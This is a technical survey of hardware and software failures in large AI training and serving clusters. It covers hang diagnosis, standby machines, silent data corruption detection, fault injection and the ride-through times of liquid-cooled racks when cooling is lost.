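The driver can report only the faults it detects. A broken network card, a broken optical cable or a GPU-to-server connection that has become slow produces no XID code. On the 504-GPU cluster, 11 of 21 individual failures had no code that automatic recovery could use to find the server.

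Predicting failures is harder still. The team collected 751 kinds of measurement from every server and compared each failing server with its 59 healthy peers. No single measurement stood out consistently, even when the same server failed twice in the same way. One GPU did show signs of decay. It replaced 254 rows of its memory with spare rows over 55 days, most of them in the last few weeks, and then the server stopped recognizing it. NVIDIA advises that operators can ignore such memory errors because the hardware corrects them. A rapid increase may still be worth watching, though one case is weak evidence.

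### Finding the faulty machine

A hang is difficult to trace because every machine ends up waiting for the others and produces no error message. ByteRobust compares stack traces, which list the functions each process is currently running. Most healthy machines are stuck at the same point, so the software treats the largest groups of matching traces as healthy and looks for what the outliers have in common. The outliers usually belong to one pipeline, a group of machines that each hold a few layers of the same copy of the model. ByteRobust then removes the whole pipeline without identifying the broken machine.

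In one case, ByteDance's recovery system removed six machines, and days of testing later showed that two had defective GPUs. On a 9,600-GPU job, it typically removes eight machines to get rid of one or two bad ones. This wastes less GPU time than finding the fault by hand. Diagnosing one hang manually took ByteDance more than an hour and a half, which would waste more than 14,400 GPU-hours on a job that size. Keeping seven healthy eight-GPU machines out of service for a whole day wastes about 1,300.

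When no machine stands out, ByteRobust runs hardware tests. If they all pass, it treats the fault as temporary and restarts the job. If the job fails again, it undoes the latest changes to the training code, because engineers keep editing the code during a run that lasts months. As a last resort, it replays a smaller version of the job twice on separate groups of machines, changing the groups the second time. With 24 machines, the first replay might fail in the group containing machines 12 to 15. The second replay puts machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 together. If that group fails, the faulty machine is 13, the only one in both groups.

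Wan and colleagues report the share of failures that each remedy resolved in 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs. Removing a machine based on the health checks resolved 32.5 percent, restarting 22.7 percent, undoing code changes 9.2 percent and the double replay 1.2 percent.

Some operators now use AI to diagnose faults. On Microsoft's platform, a language model compares measurements across servers when a fault matches no known pattern, and a second model turns the findings into a rule for future faults. Meta engineers told the @Scale conference that even experts can spend hours on a single communication timeout. They wrote a decision tree for such cases and reported strong early results from AI agents, but gave no figures.

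### Quarantine and standby machines

Microsoft's platform blocks a faulty server from the scheduler and files a repair ticket with the diagnosis attached. The cloud service moves the virtual machine to healthy hardware, and the platform tests the faulty server before returning it to use. The average time to return a server to service fell from 116 hours to 12. *SIGMA* also gives a monthly breakdown in which the time falls from 56 hours to 5, assuming replacement hardware is always available immediately.

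ByteDance keeps warm standby machines, which have passed their tests, loaded the software and gone into a low-power sleep. The company estimates a machine's daily chance of failing, calculates how many machines will fail together, and keeps enough standbys to cover 99 percent of cases. That is two for a job on 128 machines and four for a job on 1,024. These numbers imply that about 1.2 of the 1,024 machines fail per day.

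The calculation treats failures as independent, so it does not cover faults in shared equipment. In its tests, ByteDance put the chance of losing 32 machines to one broken network switch at 1 percent, and did not keep standby machines for that case.

Spare servers have to be available when a job needs them. The 504-GPU cluster had three spare servers for a 60-server job, but operators often used them for other work. After one repair, nobody had renewed a software license for the GPUs, so the servers could not rejoin the pool. For hours, the job kept trying to restart with too few servers.

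### Reloading and resuming

Loading a checkpoint from storage can take longer than replacing the machine. On the 504-GPU cluster, loading the checkpoint and training data took a median of 31 minutes. The storage system ran at only about a fifth of its maximum speed, so the team concluded that a faster network would not help much.

ByteRobust avoids remote storage by keeping copies of the training state in the memory of other machines. Because it may remove a whole pipeline at once, each machine sends its copy to a machine outside its own groups. The system saves after every training step and slows training by less than 1 percent.

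Many jobs on Microsoft's cluster failed again within 5 to 20 minutes of starting, often before training began. The team took this as a sign that some servers were already faulty when the jobs started, so it tests servers before running jobs on them.

### Restarting on the same hardware

Many failures crash the training program but leave the hardware usable. For example, after a memory error that the GPU has contained, the rest of the memory still works. A temporary network fault can also crash the program and leave the hardware usable.

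Estimates of the share of failures that a restart can fix vary widely. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites 22.7 percent from ByteDance and 73 percent from a study of 256 GPUs by He and colleagues (2023). The figures measure different things. ByteDance counted failures that a restart resolved after tests had found nothing wrong. By then it had already removed many machines, some of which might also have worked after a restart. The 73 percent is the share of failures that restarting the training processes can fix. The true share for a large cluster could be anywhere between the two.

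The Leto system speeds up recovery from these failures. Normally, the model's current state is lost when the training program fails. Leto preserves the state by having a separate program manage the memory that holds it. A second copy of the training program is kept ready on the same GPUs, already connected to the network, and takes over when the first one fails. Leto also stores redundant data in the server's main memory so it can rebuild parts of the state destroyed by a memory error.

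Kim and colleagues tested Leto on 64 A100 GPUs by causing one failure every ten minutes. Leto recovered in 19 seconds. The best existing method, which combines checkpoints held in memory with a prepared spare machine, took 88 seconds, 53 of which were spent repeating lost work. Leto raised the share of time spent on useful training from 80.5 to 91 percent, and to 94.2 percent when it also saved checkpoints less often.

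That test included only failures of the kind Leto can handle. In simulations of up to 131,072 GPUs, also with a failure every ten minutes, Leto gained 3.5 to 4.3 percentage points if half of the failures were restartable and lost 0.3 points if none were. If 22.7 percent were restartable, as at ByteDance, interpolating between those results gives a gain of less than two points. That would still be worth having on a large cluster, but it is much smaller than the headline result.

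### Slow machines and weak network links

A machine that slows down can do more damage than one that stops, because it may produce no error code. *From Detection to Recovery* cites two studies of how common this is. Wu and colleagues found slow hardware or links in 59 percent of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs, and those jobs took 35 percent longer on average. Lin and colleagues found slow workers in 42.5 percent of jobs, which wasted 10.4 percent of all GPU-hours. Lin's team mostly blamed uneven division of the work and pauses in the software, rather than faulty hardware.

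The remedy for a slowdown depends on whether hardware or software is causing it, since replacing a machine doesn't fix a software problem. Microsoft's engineers found that Python, the programming language, was pausing to clear unused memory at different times on different accelerators, so they made all the pauses happen at the same time. ByteDance traced one slowdown to an NVIDIA diagnostic tool that had removed a setting that kept the GPUs' clock speed constant.

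To find slow machines, ByteRobust compares stack traces every 10 seconds for five rounds and removes the group that most often differs from the rest. It also matches slowdowns with temperature readings to catch throttling GPUs. The 504-GPU cluster did not record the speed of each training step, so its operators noticed slow servers only by comparing whole sessions.

Network faults justify a longer wait before a machine is removed, because network cards and switches often drop out briefly and recover by themselves. ByteRobust typically waits for two alerts within five minutes. A link that stays up at reduced speed is harder to deal with. Communication software usually sets a plan at the start for which GPU sends what over which link, based on every link working at full speed. When Ferrero and colleagues simulated a weak link to one of 16 GPUs, every fixed plan slowed to the pace of that link.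 Replanning around that link raised the data rate by up to 7.1 times.

The MCCL system times the transfers that training already makes. If a link stays slow, it calculates a new plan in the background and swaps it in within about 12 milliseconds, without stopping the job. In simulations of large models, this made training up to five times as fast as it was with a fixed plan under the same fault. The team has built MCCL only on eight GPUs in two servers, so nobody yet knows how it behaves with thousands of links when several change at once.

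### Recovery while serving users

When an accelerator fails in a service that answers users, no training progress is lost, but users are left waiting. The failure halts the accelerator's whole replica, which for a large model can include dozens of accelerators. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Huawei's cloud service can continue with one fewer accelerator.

ReviveMoE is a recovery system for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialized sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each word. When an accelerator chip fails, ReviveMoE moves its requests and the text already generated for them to other chips. It then rebuilds the communication links without the failed chip. The model also needs a new execution plan for the smaller number of chips. Preparing one from scratch takes 12.9 minutes, so ReviveMoE prepares most of the plan before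 any failure and finishes it afterward in under 10 seconds.

When a chip fails, the experts on it may be lost. If other chips hold copies, the system uses those. Otherwise, it can load the experts from disk onto another chip or run without them. In an experiment with DeepSeek V3, a large open model, removing one expert in 32 reduced the model's average score on ten tests from 0.683 to about 0.68. Removing half of the experts, starting with the most used, reduced the average to 0.542 and the score on grade-school mathematics from 0.641 to 0.111.

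In simulated failures of a single chip on 80 accelerators, ReviveMoE cut recovery time from 83.1 seconds to 10.2, or to about 53 when it had to load experts from disk. The system does not handle slow chips or the loss of several servers, so it would not help with a cooling fault that stops a whole rack.

### What before-and-after comparisons cannot prove

Microsoft's cluster has the most detailed record of improvement. *SIGMA* gives these figures for 2025:

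| Month | Hardware failures recovered automatically | Average recovery time | Longest run without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 43% | 151 minutes | 24 hours |
| April | 88% | 22 minutes | 37 hours |
| May | 92% | 45 minutes | 26 hours |
| June | 96% | 7 minutes | 56 hours |
| July | 98% | 10 minutes | 80 hours |

Automation probably explains much of the faster recovery. Rule-based detection and restarts began in April, and the average recovery time fell by 85 percent that month. Software can also respond when an engineer may be asleep. But recovery time doubled in May although the automated share rose, so something else affected it too, perhaps a different mix of faults. The March baseline is also unclear, because the report describes recovery that month as entirely manual but counts 43 percent of the month's failures as automatic.

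The longer runs are weaker evidence. Restarting a job quickly does not stop it from failing. Testing servers in advance might, but the software also matured and the operators gained experience over the same months, which could explain the longer runs too. Each figure is also the best run of its month, which depends partly on luck. The most impressive claim, a 7.9-fold rise in use of the cluster, is weak evidence of better reliability. Users had reserved only 13 percent of the available hours in March, so most of the rise came from giving the machines more work.

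Comparing two methods in the same period avoids some of these problems. On the 504-GPU cluster, 4 of 12 series of automatic restarts got training going again, compared with 13 of 104 sessions that operators started by hand. The reported success rate was therefore 2.7 times as high for automatic restarts. But a series could include many attempts, and one failed 30 times in a row. Per attempt, only 4 of 61 automatic retries succeeded, or 7 percent, compared with 12.5 percent of manual starts. Median downtime was shorter with automatic restarts, at 1.9 hours against 3.3, but that median comes from only four recoveries. Operators may also have been left with the harder cases.

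ByteDance compared ByteRobust with conventional stress tests on the same kinds of incidents. After a CUDA error, ByteRobust took 93 seconds on average and the stress tests took 518. These times are not directly comparable, because ByteRobust's runs from when the fault was located until the job restarted, while the stress tests' covers the search for the fault. A fair trial would assign failures at random to the two methods and time both from the moment training stops.

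## Testing chips for wrong results that raise no error

A GPU can return a wrong answer without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The job keeps running, so the recovery steps that follow a crash don't begin. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, estimated that silent data corruption would affect training every week or two.

### How a defective chip passes its tests

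*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5,000 of every million chips in Google's data centers have defects that factory tests missed, while the industry expects 500 at most. About 1,000 per million silently corrupt data, with a range of 318 to 1,857 across 11 server platforms. ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a second-hand source, attributes a similar figure to Meta.

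One kind of defect slightly slows a signal inside the chip. Each signal must arrive before the next tick of the chip's clock, normally with time to spare. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-PRISM* that a damaged transistor or wire may use up part of that spare time without causing an error under most conditions. But at certain voltages, clock speeds or temperatures, the signal arrives too late and the chip stores a wrong value.

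Whether a defective chip gives wrong results also depends on the work it is doing. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Some failed only in particular operations or ranges of input values. One GPU multiplied matrices correctly in five number formats but wrongly in a sixth. Factories rarely spend more than a few minutes testing each chip, so they cannot try many combinations of operations, number formats and input values.

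Other defects develop later. Only 25 percent of the ByteDance faults appeared in tests before deployment, and 40 percent appeared about a year after it. The GPU vendor blamed heavy use, which gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

Memory error correction does not catch wrong results from a chip's arithmetic units. It stores a few extra bits with each number and checks them when the number is read back. Common codes can correct one flipped bit and detect two. But if an arithmetic unit computes 2 × 3 = 7, the memory stores 7 with extra bits that match 7, so later memory checks pass.

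### What one wrong number does to training

A training step has a forward pass, which computes the model's predictions and their error (the loss), and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. Most training uses a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. Flipping one of the digit bits changes a number by at most half its value, but flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.01 into about 3 × 10³⁶.

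In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) deliberately flipped bits while training small language models on one GPU. Only flips in the exponent did measurable harm. Errors in the backward pass did more damage than those in the forward pass because they went straight into the gradient. Forward-pass errors mostly faded, sometimes after a brief jump in the loss.

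Accelerators add up their gradients, so one wrong gradient changes every copy of the model. Most training software limits this damage by shrinking any gradient that is too large, but if the gradient is infinite, the software multiplies all of it by zero. Altenbernd and colleagues warn that a single bad chip could therefore waste a whole training step on thousands of GPUs.

An error that causes only a small jump in the loss can do more lasting damage than one that causes a bigger jump. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, corrupted 100,000 values at a time in two small models. Errors in the numbers that determine which words the model relates to one another barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end of training. Errors in most other parts of the forward pass caused bigger jumps that faded.

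Evidence from real faulty hardware is rarer. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they corrupted data. They paired each with a healthy server and ran identical training on both. Healthy servers produced results identical to the last bit, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

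The errors changed the gradient by at most 5.1 percent. When the team trained models from scratch, the loss looked the same on faulty and healthy servers, although the models' weights drifted apart. When the team trained a finished model further on specific tasks, most results were about as good as on healthy hardware. But on one server the loss jumped near the end of training, and the model got every question wrong on a test where the version trained on healthy hardware scored 91 percent. On two other servers, the loss made similar jumps earlier in training and recovered. A follow-up on real faulty hardware, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, found that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is.

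### How often it happens

In 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, or one per 1.9 million. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have an incident every 35 hours at Meta's rate, or every 19 hours at ByteDance's.

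Meta's true rate was probably higher than it reported, because it counted only faults that stopped the job, and only 3 of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible training failure. ByteDance's incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to 5 in the second, as operators removed the faulty GPUs.

### Screening and periodic tests

Before a server joins a cluster, operators run demanding calculations on it and compare the results with known answers. On one Google platform, a few days of such tests found 12 percent of the defective machines. Tests after machines entered service, run while they were idle or out for repair, found another 29 percent. Engineers found 49 percent by investigating crashes and other suspicious signs, and checks built into important software found the remaining 10 percent.

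The GPU vendor's diagnostic test can take more than eight hours. ByteDance teams have reported three different detection rates for it: about 70 percent of faulty machines, 30 percent, and 25 percent (2 of 8). Lei and colleagues, who reported the lowest rate, note that their eight machines had already passed strict tests before entering the cluster, so machines with easily detected faults had been screened out.

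The main weakness of any test is that the fault may not occur while the test runs. On Google's known defective AI accelerators, the median rate during training was one wrong output per 1,090 hours of checked computation. One faulty ByteDance GPU trained the same small model 50 times, and only one run went wrong. At that rate, an operator would need about 150 runs for a 95 percent chance of catching the fault. Another GPU failed a test, passed every test after a reboot, and failed again a month later.

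Manufacturers also have difficulty reproducing these faults. Google sends fewer than 10 percent of its defective chips back to them for analysis, choosing the most promising cases, and they cannot reproduce the fault in 36 percent of those.

### Replaying a suspicious step

An operator can also repeat a training step and check whether the result changes. In the training run that *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes, Google's software immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared intermediate results from each accelerator to find the faulty one. This took a few minutes, compared with many hours in earlier runs.

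The software repeated about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of those repeats confirmed a hardware fault, which works out to about one corrupted step in every 6,700. Most alarms were false, but each required little more than one extra step.

Replay works only if healthy hardware gives exactly the same answer every time. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. ByteDance fixes the order of all calculations and messages, which changes the time per step by less than 0.01 percent.

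Repeating a step only when measurements look suspicious will miss errors that leave those measurements normal, as many did in the study by Ma and colleagues. Repeating the step on the same chip can also produce the same wrong answer, so a persistent fault may show up only when the step runs on other hardware.

Altenbernd and colleagues tested a method that flags sudden changes in the size of the model's updates. Without it, each injected fault set training back by the equivalent of 30 to 40 steps. Repeating the flagged steps brought the loss back to normal, and the method slowed training by about 1 percent. However, the team switched the fault off during the repeat, which made recovery easier.

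### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplications make up most of the work in training. A checksum tests the result of one without repeating all of it. Suppose a chip multiplies matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by matrix B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8):

1. The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93.
2. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these two sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. These match the row totals, as they always should.
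3. If the chip computes 54 instead of 50, the second row adds up to 97. The mismatch reveals an error of 4 somewhere in that row.
4. The same check on the columns gives 76 instead of 72 for the second column. The error is therefore in the second row and second column, and subtracting 4 corrects it.

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the row check takes about 1/2,000 as much arithmetic as the multiplication. But it misses errors in the same row that cancel out, such as +4 and −4, which the column check would catch.

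Rounding is a bigger problem for checksums. The bfloat16 format rounds every number between 32 and 64 to the nearest quarter. In a row of 4,096 such numbers, the rounding errors typically add up to between 4 and 5, enough to hide a chip error of 4. Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their faulty servers and could not detect errors reliably.

Lei and colleagues avoided this problem by computing checksums from the running totals inside the multiplication, which GPUs keep in a more precise 32-bit format and round only at the end. Checksums computed after rounding worked as well only when errors were about 10,000 times larger. The method requires access to the inside of the multiplication, but *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) points out that most training relies on vendors' closed software, which operators cannot modify.

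Checksums also don't cover many other operations. ByteDance's system, AEGIS, checks some of these by using repetition that is already part of training. To save memory, training software often discards results from the forward pass and computes them again in the backward pass. AEGIS compares compact fingerprints of the two results, which should be identical. This comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents. The whole system slowed training by just 0.86 percent, partly because it checked only a sample of the multiplications.

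### Comparing replicas

The copies of the model in a training job work on different data, so their gradients differ even when all the chips are working correctly. Instead of comparing gradients, the operator can compare the copies' weights after each step, which should be identical. This check misses any error that entered before the gradients were added up, because every copy then received the same wrong total.

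Ma and colleagues propose adding a shadow replica, which repeats the work of a different group of accelerators at each step. In a job with 100 groups, this would need about 1 percent more hardware and check each group once every 100 steps. It would catch a chip that fails often but could take a long time to catch one that fails rarely.

ByteDance compares replicas only after something looks wrong. Its diagnosis system, SDCHunter, splits the cluster into two halves and gives both the same data. It then compares fingerprints of the results that pass from one stage of the model to the next. This takes fewer than 100 steps and adds less than 4 percent to the time per step. Operators can remove the suspect group and resume training within an hour, then look for the faulty GPU separately. If the two halves' results differ and it is unclear which half is wrong, a third replica is used to find out.

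Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter found every confirmed defective GPU in their comparison, while other practical methods found 17.5 to 50 percent. These percentages fit a sample of 40 GPUs, the same number SDCHunter had found in production, so its perfect score may come from how the team chose the sample.

Fingerprinting the result of every operation to check for errors made a step take almost eight times as long. Heavy monitoring can also hide faults. On two faulty GPUs, it lowered the error rate, probably because it changed the timing of the work.

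### Injecting faults to test recovery

Engineers also cause faults deliberately to test whether the recovery system detects them and responds correctly. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 72,550 repair tickets from four years of work on one AI platform. In 49 percent of them, the fault crossed between layers, such as from hardware to firmware or from firmware to the software that manages repairs. Tickets involving all four layers took an average of 36.5 days to resolve, compared with 5.5 days for those involving only one.

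The usual tests check one layer at a time. They might confirm that firmware reports two faults on a server correctly, but not that the automatic repairs for those faults work together. On three platforms, test plans with 233 to 459 tests covered only 20 to 25 percent of the known paths by which faults spread. The team's adaptive method chooses each test according to the results so far:

1. Engineers draw a map of how faults spread, using repair tickets or, for new platforms, design documents.
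2. The software scores each possible test. The score depends on how often that fault has occurred, how much of the system it could affect and how many untested paths it would cover.
3. Engineers run the test with the highest score, add any unexpected paths to the map and score the remaining tests again.

The method covered every path on the map in 9 to 12 tests. Nearly all of these were simulations that used past repair tickets in place of real faults. The team checked only four paths on actual hardware, and all four behaved as predicted. Full coverage is expected, because the method keeps choosing tests until no path on the map is left. The map itself may omit silent corruption that never led to a repair ticket.

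### How closely injected faults resemble real defects

Most injection studies briefly flip random bits, as a cosmic ray might, but real defects are more regular. Every fault AEGIS found recurred on the same GPU, after anything from seconds to days. One produced wrong numbers in groups of four at regular intervals, and engineers traced it to a single execution unit. Xia and colleagues' protection computes some results twice and assumes that a fault will not affect both in the same way. That assumption is less safe when the defect is persistent.

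*Sketching the Error, Not the Product* notes that when a bit flips in a running total, the resulting error is often much smaller than the value of that bit, because the chip keeps adding numbers afterward.

Tyagi and colleagues made their injected faults more realistic by simulating defects in the circuits of NVIDIA's H100 GPU. They recorded over 6,000 patterns of wrong output, such as small square patches or whole damaged rows, and used them in 7,664 training runs. The models withstood rare faults, but moderate fault rates in some circuits and number formats made training fail completely. Each run had only one defect, and the team had to choose how often it was active. The simulation shows the effects a defect can have but does not measure how common such defects are.

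SDCHunter detected 91 percent of injected faults and all of the confirmed real ones, so injected faults are not necessarily easier to find. The gap may exist because a real fault enters the sample only after somebody has noticed it.

### Estimating the errors that nobody detects

Any count of silent errors leaves out those that went undetected. Mitra and colleagues therefore call their figures for individual platforms a lower bound. Lei and colleagues repeated whole training jobs and investigated unexplained crashes to look for faults that AEGIS had missed. They found one more faulty GPU, whose errors occurred in a part of the computation that AEGIS did not monitor, and say they cannot rule out others.

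More testing helps only up to a point. The rarest fault that Zheng and colleagues confirmed appeared in one replay out of 100 million. An operator would need about 300 million replays to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

Comparing the results of two detection methods gives a rough estimate of how many bad chips both missed. Suppose one method finds ten bad chips and another finds eight, with four in common. The second method caught 40 percent of the first method's chips. If it also caught 40 percent of all bad chips, there are 20 in total, and both methods missed six. This assumes the methods are independent. In practice, a fault that one method misses is often hard for the other to find too, so the true total is probably higher.

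## Laboratory tests of cooling loss in liquid-cooled racks

Engineers can study a cooling failure by switching off a pump and measuring the ride-through time, which Davis and Bizo (2023), in *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*, define as the worst-case time between a loss of cooling and the interruption of computing. In published tests of liquid-cooled servers, it ranges from 23 seconds to more than half an hour, depending mostly on whether the coolant kept moving.

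### Loss of flow and loss of heat rejection

When the pumps in a coolant distribution unit (CDU) stop, the coolant stops circulating, a failure called loss of flow. Heat then builds up in the chip, the cold plate and the small amount of coolant inside the plate. Cold water elsewhere in the building doesn't help, because nothing carries the chip's heat to it.

In a loss of heat rejection, the CDU's pumps keep running but something farther along has stopped, such as a chiller or the pump for the building's water. The coolant still takes heat away from the chips, but it comes back warmer each time. How long this can go on depends mainly on how much water there is to warm up:

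time = kilograms of water × 4.19 × temperature rise ÷ power

Warming a kilogram of water by 1 °C takes 4.19 kilojoules, so a 120-kilowatt rack heats 100 litres of water by 10 °C in about 35 seconds. With 2,000 litres, the same rise takes nearly 12 minutes. These figures assume that the water mixes evenly and absorbs all the heat. A load of 120 kilowatts is realistic, because Lenovo lists 118 kilowatts of liquid-cooled power for its version of NVIDIA's GB300 rack, plus 18 kilowatts of air-cooled power.

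The water's permitted temperature rise matters as much as its volume. A site that supplies its racks with 35 °C water can let it warm by 10 °C before reaching the 45 °C limit of NVIDIA's current racks. A site that already supplies water at 45 °C to save energy has no margin, however big its tanks are.

### Stopping the pumps at Binghamton University

The 30-second figure that ASHRAE cites for liquid-cooled servers comes from a 2017 experiment at Binghamton University. *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, by Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia, describes the test, which used one rack of 14 servers. Cold plates cooled the processors, and fans cooled everything else. Two pumps in series circulated a coolant of water and 15 percent propylene glycol. The team held the servers at a fixed load, stopped both pumps and recorded when the most powerful processors,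 rated at 160 watts, began to throttle.

| Processor load | Time to throttling, 45 °C coolant | Time to throttling, 20 °C coolant |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23 seconds | 34 seconds |
| 25% | 56 seconds | 82 seconds |
| Idle | 305 seconds | 353 seconds |

Coolant that was 25 °C colder delayed throttling by only 11 seconds at full load, while cutting the load to a quarter delayed it by 33 seconds. The throttling times for idle servers are doubtful, because the paper also states that idle servers did not throttle. When the pumps stopped for a minute at full load, the 95-watt processors throttled but the 80-watt ones did not.

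A hot chip also leaks more current, which heats it somewhat further. At full load with 45 °C coolant, this leakage raised the processor's power by 6 percent before throttling brought it down.

Stopping only one of the two pumps had almost no effect. The flow fell to 68 percent of normal, and in a separate test at about that flow, the processor ran at 61.8 °C instead of 61.1 °C. Alkharabsheh and colleagues expected one pump to be enough even for a full rack of 42 servers. However, each server would then get 0.22 litres a minute, and they had not tested flows below 0.3.

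The Binghamton servers had far more coolant than they needed, so a modern rack may not tolerate losing a third of its flow as easily. Each Binghamton processor released about 105 watts into a flow of 1.1 litres a minute, or roughly 10 litres a minute per kilowatt. *Project Deschutes* (Kabbani, 2025) describes Google's newest CDU, which supplies about 1,900 litres a minute for 2,000 kilowatts, or just under 1 litre a minute per kilowatt. At that rate, water warms by about 15 °C as it passes through the servers. Losing a third of the flow would raise that to 22 °C, whereas the same loss added less than 1 °C in the Binghamton rack.

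### Stopping the building's water instead

*Flow Disruptions and Mitigation in Virtualized Water-Cooled Data Centers*, by Puvvadi, Desu and colleagues, describes a second Binghamton experiment, from 2019, which tested the loss of coolant flow and the loss of building water separately on a similar rack of 16 servers. When the team stopped the coolant, the processors throttled within 35 seconds, from 3.1 gigahertz to 0.7. When the team left the coolant running and cut off the building's water, the processors warmed slowly and never reached the throttling temperature. After 31 minutes, all the servers' fans were running at full speed, which the team treated as the limit because it wears out the fans.

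The half-hour figure comes from a rack that drew less than 5 kilowatts in total. Puvvadi and colleagues calculated that the water in the pipes and heat exchanger could still absorb 2,541 kilojoules of heat, which a 120-kilowatt rack would produce in 21 seconds.

In 2024, Heydari, Gharaibeh and colleagues from NVIDIA and Binghamton tested a partial loss of heat rejection at a more realistic power in *Exploring the Impact of CRAH Unit Partial Failure in Hybrid-Cooled Data Centers*. They filled three racks with electric heaters that produced 129 kilowatts in total. The CDUs passed the heat to the room's air, as is common in buildings without a cooling water supply. When the team switched off one of the room's two air handlers, the coolant warmed from 40 to 45 °C and the heaters from 80 to 85 °C over 15 minutes. The experiment shows that liquid-cooled racks can depend on the room's air, but the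 heaters produced only 43 kilowatts per rack and one air handler was still working.

### What the tests imply for today's chips

The most powerful processors in the Binghamton experiments draw far less power than current accelerators. *Generative Design for Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling for Data Centers* (2026) gives 1,200 watts for each GPU in NVIDIA's GB200, and the newest racks no longer have fans to remove some of the heat.

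Vertiv gives no measurement to support its claim that a high-power chip can overheat in less than a second, but the 2017 results allow a rough check. A processor giving off about 140 watts warmed from 61 °C to its throttling point of 87 °C in 23 seconds. With the same cold plate, a 1,200-watt chip would warm by the same 26 degrees in under 3 seconds. It would take longer in practice because a larger chip has a larger cold plate, which stores more heat, and the coolant keeps moving briefly while the pumps slow down. The chip could warm that much in less than a second only if it and the cold plate together stored no more heat than about 120 grams of copper. A few seconds is therefore more plausible, unless the chip was already within a few degrees of its limit.

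Nobody had published a proper measurement by late 2025. ASHRAE invited bids that December for research project 1972, with a budget of about $350,000, because there was no published data on how quickly coolant may safely warm up. The plan includes:

- finding how long several high-power servers run before throttling, up to the most powerful on the market
- repeating the test with coolant between 20 and 50 °C
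- cutting the flow by 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent, to see whether powerful chips also tolerate a partial loss
- stopping the building's water for 75, 150 and 225 seconds, with tanks that hold at least one, two and three minutes' worth of cooling

The project will also collect failure data from operators, although ASHRAE warns that companies are reluctant to admit failures. Quirk, who drafted the original proposal, explained in a podcast that as of February 2026 ASHRAE had only recently awarded the contract and had no guidance to offer yet (Seter, Demetriou and Quirk (2026), in *Liquid Cooling in Data Centers, Part 3*).

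Newer evidence comes mainly from computer models. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (Wild, 2026) describes a simulation of a complete power failure. With no batteries for the cooling equipment and no stored cold water, temperatures exceeded ASHRAE's limits within seconds. The simulated temperatures of the water entering and leaving the storage tanks were within 0.2 °C of those in a live test in October 2025, but chip temperatures were not compared. Wild works for Cundall, an engineering firm that sells this kind of analysis.

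### Batteries for the pumps

If only the servers have battery backup, a power failure stops the coolant flow while the chips keep running at full power. Connecting the CDU's pumps to a UPS prevents this, and Alkharabsheh and colleagues recommended it after their experiment.

Backing up the coolant pumps requires little extra battery capacity. Google's new coolant distribution unit uses 74 kilowatts to remove 2,000 kilowatts of heat, so backing up its pumps adds less than 4 percent to the load on the batteries. Running the pumps for five minutes takes about 6 kilowatt-hours.

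The pumps may need their own UPS. According to Vertiv, a pump motor can draw up to 1.5 times its normal current when it starts, which can trip a UPS designed for servers. Vertiv also says a voltage dip of 10 to 15 percent can stop the motor. Operators can test both claims on their own equipment.

In a power failure, batteries can keep the pumps running but not the chillers, which need much more power. The rack then has a loss of heat rejection instead of a loss of flow. In the rack with 100 litres of water, this extends the ride-through from a few seconds to about half a minute. Batteries do not help if a pump breaks or a pipe leaks.

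### Buffer tanks

A buffer tank holds cold water that the pumps can circulate until the chillers recover. In Wild's simulations, adding tanks helped more than adding batteries.

The size of the tank depends on how long the chillers take to restart. ACHR News assumed that the generators start within 10 seconds, the chillers regain power after 45 seconds, and cooling returns to full capacity after eight and a half minutes. By the formula above, a 120-kilowatt rack would need about 1,500 litres to limit the temperature rise to 10 °C over that period. Racks drawing 100 megawatts in total would need about 1.2 million litres, or half an Olympic swimming pool. The true requirement is somewhat smaller, since the chillers recover in stages. A site that uses only dry coolers has no chillers to restart, so its tank might need to cover only the half-minute or so until the pumps and fans are running again.

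A tank can only cool the chips if a pump moves its water to them, so the pump needs battery backup. If the chillers fail to restart, the tank gives the operator only a few minutes to shut down the servers before it runs out. Hot water can prevent the restart. According to Wild, chillers in Sydney received such warm water after a failure that the pressure inside them rose too high, and they shut down again within minutes.

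### Spare pumps and CDUs

Besides keeping spare CDUs, operators can have a spare pump and duplicate power connections inside each CDU, as Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026) describes. If the spare pump starts only after the main pump fails, the chips may overheat while the spare gets up to speed. DCD's *ASHRAE publishes liquid cooling guidelines as chip power moves into uncharted territory* reports that ASHRAE therefore recommends active redundancy, which keeps cooling going during the changeover.

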